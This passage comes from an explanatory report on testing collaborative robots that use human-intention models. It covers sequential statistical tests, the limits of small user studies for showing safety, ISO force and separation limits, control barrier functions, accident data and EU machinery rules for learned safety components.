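Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP for comparing robot control software. The experimenter first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable rate of false positives. STEP spreads that rate evenly over the trials, so with 5 percent and at most 50 trials per version, each check may add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a false positive. Before the trials begin, STEP calculates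 which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point.

On a towel-folding task, one version succeeded in 56 percent of 50 trials and the other in 92 percent. STEP would have detected this difference after 19 to 23 trials per version, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. Two closer comparisons, 59 against 68 percent and 68 against 76 percent, remained inconclusive even with 100 trials per version. Snyder and colleagues estimate that differences of this size would need about 500 per version, and the formula for fixed samples gives 445 and 490. Sequential testing therefore reduces the number of trials needed to detect large differences, but small ones still need far more than the 10 to 60 trials typical of robot studies.

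Scoring partial success can reduce the number further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present N-SCORE, a test that accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps completed. It works like a series of bets that the new robot is better. The evidence X starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the experimenter updates it:

new X = X × [1 + ξ × (new robot's score − old robot's score)]

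ξ (xi), between 0 and 1, is the share of the evidence placed on the next bet. With ξ at 0.5, X grows by half when only the new robot succeeds and falls by half when only the old one does. For a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the experimenter stops when X reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which takes eight wins without a loss. N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in, using only earlier trials.

On five tasks with physical robots, a fixed plan required 500 trials in total. STEP needed 376 when each trial was scored as a success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 when trials could earn partial credit. Partial credit also gave conclusive results in two comparisons where success rates did not. However, it measures something different from success rate, because a robot that completes more steps on average may not finish the whole task more often.

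STEP and N-SCORE both assume independent trials, and their developers tested them on robots working without a human partner. Six carries by the same person would break that assumption. But N-SCORE accepts any score between 0 and 1, so an experimenter could treat each person as one trial and enter their success rates with and without the intention model. If everyone's rate were 30 percentage points higher with the model, X could grow by at most 30 percent per person, so passing 20 would take at least 12 people. With a gain of 5 points, it would take at least 62.

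## Can a small user study establish that the robot is safe?

A small user study can't establish that a robot is safe, because serious injuries are too rare to show up in one. A robot that injured someone once every thousand hours would hurt a full-time co-worker nearly twice a year, yet almost every study of ten or twenty people would end without an injury. The case for safety has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as measured contact forces and protective functions that work whatever the intention model predicts.

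### No injuries in 57 trials

Suppose each trial has a probability p of injuring someone. The chance of completing n independent trials without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Huang and colleagues ran 57 trials with their checking robot, averaging 167 seconds each. If nobody was hurt, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/57, or about 5 percent per trial. The trials lasted 2.6 hours in total, so dividing 3 by 2.6 gives an upper bound of about 1.1 injuries per hour. The arm's slow speed is a good reason to believe the robot was safer than that, but 2.6 hours without an injury is too short a time to show it.

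Even this bound treats the 57 trials as independent, although only ten people did them. If the danger comes from a habit that some people have, such as reaching under the robot's arm, finding no harm among ten people is compatible with up to 26 percent of the population having that habit.

### What the industrial target measures

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a to level e. At level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure. That would take one robot running day and night about 340 years, or a thousand robots working 2,000 hours a year a year and a half.

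The target limits dangerous failures of a safety function, not injuries. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when needed, for example if a protective stop can no longer halt the arm. Such a failure leads to an injury only if a person gets in the way before anyone repairs it. People can also get hurt while every safety function is working, for instance if an engineer has set the force limit too high. The 1.1 injuries per hour and the target therefore measure different things, but they differ by a factor of about a million, which shows how little 2.6 hours can establish.

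Manufacturers usually calculate the failure rate from reliability data for the components instead of waiting for failures. The calculation also takes into account whether a second circuit takes over when one fails and how many faults the system detects by itself. It covers hardware that breaks or wears out. For programming mistakes, the standard sets rules for developing and testing the software rather than using a failure rate.

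A trained neural network can make mistakes even when no part is broken and the code has no errors. Suppose a network has to detect people approaching the arm, and someone approaches ten times an hour. To miss someone less than once in a million hours, it must miss fewer than one approach in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million approaches without a miss. Thirty video frames of the same approach don't count as 30 tests, because a network that misses a person in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

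### What the laboratory leaves out

More hours of testing in the same laboratory would not fully solve the problem, because the trials are less risky than ordinary work. In Yang and Mavrogiannis's carrying trials, an experimenter had an emergency stop, which can prevent an injury so that only a failed trial is recorded. Huang and colleagues limited their robot arm to 30 percent of its full speed, which left it with only 9 percent of its full-speed kinetic energy. Participants are usually adults who have just heard how the robot works and know that someone is watching.

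The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also requires manufacturers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the instructions don't intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. A tired worker might reach past the arm to catch a falling part, or an untrained colleague might lean in to ask a question. Experimenters can't ethically stage the most dangerous of these situations with real people, so a user study leaves out the cases that matter most for safety.

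### Feeling safe and being safe

Studies often report how safe people felt, which is a poor substitute for measuring how safe they were. Huang and colleagues' participants felt less safe with intention tracking, although there was no evidence of more injuries. None of Xu and colleagues' participants complained about the hand bumps. People also can't tell that a stop circuit is faulty until they need it. Trusting the robot could even increase the risk if it leads people to stop watching the arm.

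Perceived safety is still worth measuring in its own right, because the European Union's machinery law requires manufacturers to address the psychological stress of working with a machine as well as dangerous contact.

Average distance is also weak evidence of safety, because the safe distance depends on the robot's speed and how quickly it can stop.

### Limits on distance and force

Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to make a robot slow down or stop before a person can reach it while it is moving dangerously. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO has since incorporated into ISO 10218-2:2025, gives a formula for the distance. In simplified form:

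required distance = v_person × (T_react + T_stop) + v_robot × T_react + B + M

T_react is the time the system takes to respond, T_stop is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. M is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach before the sensors detect them. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification gives 1.6 metres per second as the assumed approach speed. The robots below are invented.

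| | Fast robot (1 m/s) | Slow robot (0.25 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Distance the person covers | 0.64 m | 0.32 m |
| Distance the robot covers before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.01 m |
| Margin | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.09 m | 0.56 m |

One metre of separation is more than enough for the slow robot but not enough for the fast one, so the average distances of 0.96 and 1.07 metres reported by Faroni and colleagues can't show whether their robot was ever too close. It would be more useful to measure how long the robot kept moving while closer than the required distance.

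The formula assumes that the person heads straight for the robot, even if the intention model predicts that they will walk away. This makes the protection robust, but a robot that has to stop half a metre from people can't hand them a screwdriver. Close work usually relies on power and force limiting, which allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press or hit.

For a trapped hand, ISO/TS 15066 sets a limit of 140 newtons, and for a brief impact it allows twice as much. The limits for the chest are the same, but a trapped face may take only 65 newtons. Engineers can convert an impact limit into a maximum speed by treating the body part as a mass on a spring:

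v = F / √(μ × k)

F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ comes from 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot.

| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Maximum speed, 10 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75,000 N/m | 1.4 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25,000 N/m | 0.6 m/s |

The arm can push a hand aside because a hand is light, but a chest hardly moves. Adding a 10-kilogram load to the robot would lower the speed limit for contact with the chest to about 0.5 metres per second, which matters when a person and a robot carry an object together.

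There are also limits on pressure. If an arm presses a screwdriver tip of 0.2 square centimetres into a trapped hand with 140 newtons, the pressure is 700 newtons per square centimetre. The limits for different parts of the hand are only about 190 to 300, so the tool could make the arm exceed the pressure limit even when it is within the force limit.

Engineers can check both limits by running the robot into a sensor at working speed, with the real tool attached. This gives direct evidence about the severity of contact without putting anyone at risk. However, the pressure limits are based on when 100 healthy adults started to feel pain, so they don't show what would be safe for a child or a frail patient.

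### When the prediction is wrong

A protective function should still work if the intention model is completely wrong. It therefore can't rely on the model's output or share a vulnerable sensor with it, as the collision avoidance in Huang and colleagues' prototype did.

With an independent protective stop, improving the intention model may do little to prevent injuries. Suppose the model mistakenly sends the arm towards someone's hand once an hour. The stop catches every mistake until it breaks, which happens once in a million hours, and nobody notices the fault until the arm hits someone about an hour later. The first hit then comes after about a million hours on average, and nearly all of that time passes before the stop breaks.

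If a better model makes only one such mistake every ten hours, the hit comes about nine hours later, which hardly changes how often hits happen. Making the stop ten times as reliable would make hits ten times rarer. The better model is still useful because the robot has to stop only a tenth as often. It would also help prevent injuries if regular inspections found most broken stops before the next mistake.

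Stopping isn't always enough, especially when two partners share a load. A sudden stop can jerk a heavy box or leave the person holding most of its weight. European Union law requires that nothing the machine is holding falls. The two lost grips in Yang and Mavrogiannis's trials involved a light storage box, but the same failure with a much heavier load could crush a foot.

*Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) describes the drawback of always assuming the worst case. It draws three circles around a worker: one for normal work, one for fully stretched arms and one for a fall. If the circles had radii of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.8 metres, their areas would be about 0.8, 2.5 and 10 square metres. A robot that always kept out of the largest circle would have little space left to work in.

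Yusuf and colleagues proposed having the robot choose a circle based on what it observes about the person, including their mood, and tested the approach in simulation. This frees up space but makes safety depend on how accurately the robot reads the person. If someone trips while the robot is using the smallest circle, the robot may be too close to stop in time. It would be safer to use the choice of circle to plan efficient movements and rely on a separate layer to protect the person.

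### Proofs and their assumptions

A mathematical proof can cover far more situations than a user study if its assumptions hold. One common tool is the control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from an unsafe state. The controller then limits how quickly that margin can shrink.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.2 metres from a person. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.2 metres, and let the controller require that

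rate of change of h ≥ −2h

The gap can close at up to 1 metre per second when h is 0.5 metres, but at only 0.2 metres per second when h is 0.1 metres. The permitted speed falls to zero as h does, so the robot never crosses the limit if the person stands still.

If the proof assumes that the person approaches at no more than 0.3 metres per second, the controller has to subtract this from the robot's permitted speed. At h = 0.1, this gives −0.1, so the robot has to back away at 0.1 metres per second. If the person lunges at 2 metres per second, that assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the robot measures the distance correctly and can back away as fast as required.

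*Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) makes a similar assumption about force, treating the person's input as an unknown disturbance that never exceeds a fixed maximum. Developers could estimate the maximum from calibration trials, biomechanical limits or past data. A startled person might exceed it, so the controller adds safety margins, as well as slack variables that let it relax a constraint when it can't meet them all. Relaxing a constraint may be better than having no valid command, but the strict safety guarantee doesn't hold while a safety constraint is relaxed.

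The same system also aims to keep the person's attention above a safe minimum. In its equations, attention declines faster during complex tasks and recovers with trust and prompts such as alarms. A proof based on these equations applies only to the modelled attention and can't establish that a real worker is paying attention. The tests were simulations, so they don't show whether people behave as the equations assume.

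Probabilistic planners have a similar weakness. Fisac and colleagues' confidence-aware drone, for example, limits its estimated risk of collision, but the true risk could be higher if the estimate is wrong.

### Searching for failures

Ordinary trials mostly repeat ordinary situations. Developers can find rare failures sooner by having software search for situations in which the robot does badly.

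*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a search could work in a video game where a person and a robot cook soup. A neural network trained on kitchens designed by people generates new layouts. A second program makes each kitchen usable with as few changes as possible, for example by ensuring that both players can reach the pot. A search algorithm then simulates the team in each kitchen, keeps the best example of each pattern of teamwork, and looks for patterns it hasn't found yet.

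The kitchen layout changed the teamwork even though the robot ran the same planning algorithm. When the partners followed a joint plan, one of them did all the work in some kitchens with narrow corridors, while they shared it almost equally in kitchens with everything close together. An online study with real players also found significant differences in fluency between kitchens. A robot tested in only one layout may behave differently in another.

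Fontaine and colleagues measured teamwork, not harm, but a safety search could use the same method to look for high-speed contact or moments when the robot can't stop in time. It could vary the person's movements as well as the room.

Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in a real workplace, because the software is designed to pick unusual cases. The results also depend on how the simulated person behaves. In one version of the cooking game, the simulated person always chose the most urgent task and ignored what the robot was doing. A search with that person could miss an accident that happens when someone jumps out of the robot's way. So finding no failures is encouraging only to the extent that the simulation covers what people really do.

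### Accident records

Accident records cover far more working hours than any experiment. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. Stationary robots were involved in 83 percent of them, and many of the workers were hit while maintaining a robot. *Robot-Related Injuries in the Workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents that caused 93 injuries in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Finger amputations were among the most common injuries from stationary robots.

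These records show which hazards have already hurt people, and the deaths during maintenance are a reason to test more than normal operation. The counts can't be converted to a risk per hour without knowing how long people worked near robots. The severe injury reports mainly cover amputations, eye losses and hospital admissions, so they leave out most minor injuries and near-misses. The totals also don't separate robots with intention models from those without, so they can't show whether the models make accidents more or less likely.

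European countries must now report accident data to the European Commission every five years. The first data were due by 20 July 2025 and the Commission's report on them by 20 July 2026, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a summary by IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software. The data are meant to help decide which machines need stricter checks. They may include little about collaboration, because the current list of those machines includes saws, presses and safety components that use machine learning, but no category for robots.

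The EU law also requires the Commission to assess whether the data are sufficient and suitable for comparisons. Data on working hours, robot speed and the type of task would make the figures much more useful.

### European rules for learned safety components

The machinery law was due to apply from 14 January 2027, but a correction in July 2023 changed the date to 20 January 2027. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, still gave the corrected date in August 2026. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives had asked to postpone some requirements, including those for self-evolving control systems, partly because technical standards were not ready.

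The law requires an independent body to assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform safety functions. If such a system is built into a machine, the assessment covers only that system. The law's stated reasons include that these systems are opaque and depend on data.

Whether an intention model needs this assessment depends on what the robot uses it for.

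| Software or device | Independent assessment of this part? |
|---|---|
| Intention model that only chooses which tool to fetch | No, if it performs no safety function |
| Network that stops the arm for people and keeps learning | Yes |
| Network that stops the arm for people but no longer learns | Unclear |
| Conventional sensor that detects people | Not if the manufacturer follows a suitable harmonised standard |

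A harmonised standard is a European standard that manufacturers can follow to show that they meet the law.

The third row matters most in practice, because developers usually stop training a network before they sell the machine. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a network still counts as self-evolving because its behaviour came from learning. The law's introduction excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network that no longer learns seems to fit the first part, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. Intertek's reading is the more cautious one, though the company sells assessments of AI systems.

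Official guidance has not settled this question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the European Commission had released four chapters of its own guide. The group writing the draft on AI-supported safety functions had not yet fully approved it. The finished guide won't be legally binding.

The law also forbids self-evolving control systems from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year. The records could help investigators reconstruct an accident, but they don't show beforehand that accidents will be rare.

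The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, has since changed how the machinery law relates to the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will become part of the machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks, explains that manufacturers would otherwise have faced overlapping rules for devices such as cameras that detect people. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the amendment, which requires the new rules to apply by 2 August 2028.

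According to the Department for the Economy's memorandum, an AI system in a machine is high-risk if the machine belongs to a category that is subject to independent assessment and the system either is intended to protect people or property or could endanger them if it fails. AI used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify. The UK government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present.

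These rules give developers a good reason to keep the intention model separate from the safety functions. If the model only helps the robot choose its next task, developers can improve it without every mistake becoming a safety failure. But if the robot has no other way to avoid hitting someone, the model is a safety function, even if developers call it a convenience feature.

### What small studies can still reveal

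Experimenters can find and fix a hazard without knowing how often it occurs. If a hazard occurs in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| How often the hazard occurs | Chance of seeing it in 57 trials |
|---|---|
| Once in 20 trials | 95% |
| Once in 100 trials | 44% |
| Once in 1,000 trials | 6% |

Small studies are therefore good at finding common hazards. Xu and colleagues, for example, could see what to work on without knowing the exact rate of hand bumps. A real person may also do something no designer thought to simulate. For these reasons, user studies are a sensible step before wider use, provided separate protective measures are already in place.

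Experimenters could get more safety information from the same number of people by recording every use of the emergency stop and the force and speed of every contact. A light touch at low speed and a blow that the experimenter narrowly prevented both count as "no injury", but only the second calls for an immediate redesign. However, the ratio of light touches to serious injuries isn't fixed, so halving the touches doesn't necessarily halve the injuries.

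Fixing a hazard changes the robot, so the experimenters need to test it again. If the original problem occurred once in 20 trials, another 57 trials without it would be good evidence that the fix had made it rarer. If the fix introduced a new problem that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the same test would miss it 94 percent of the time.
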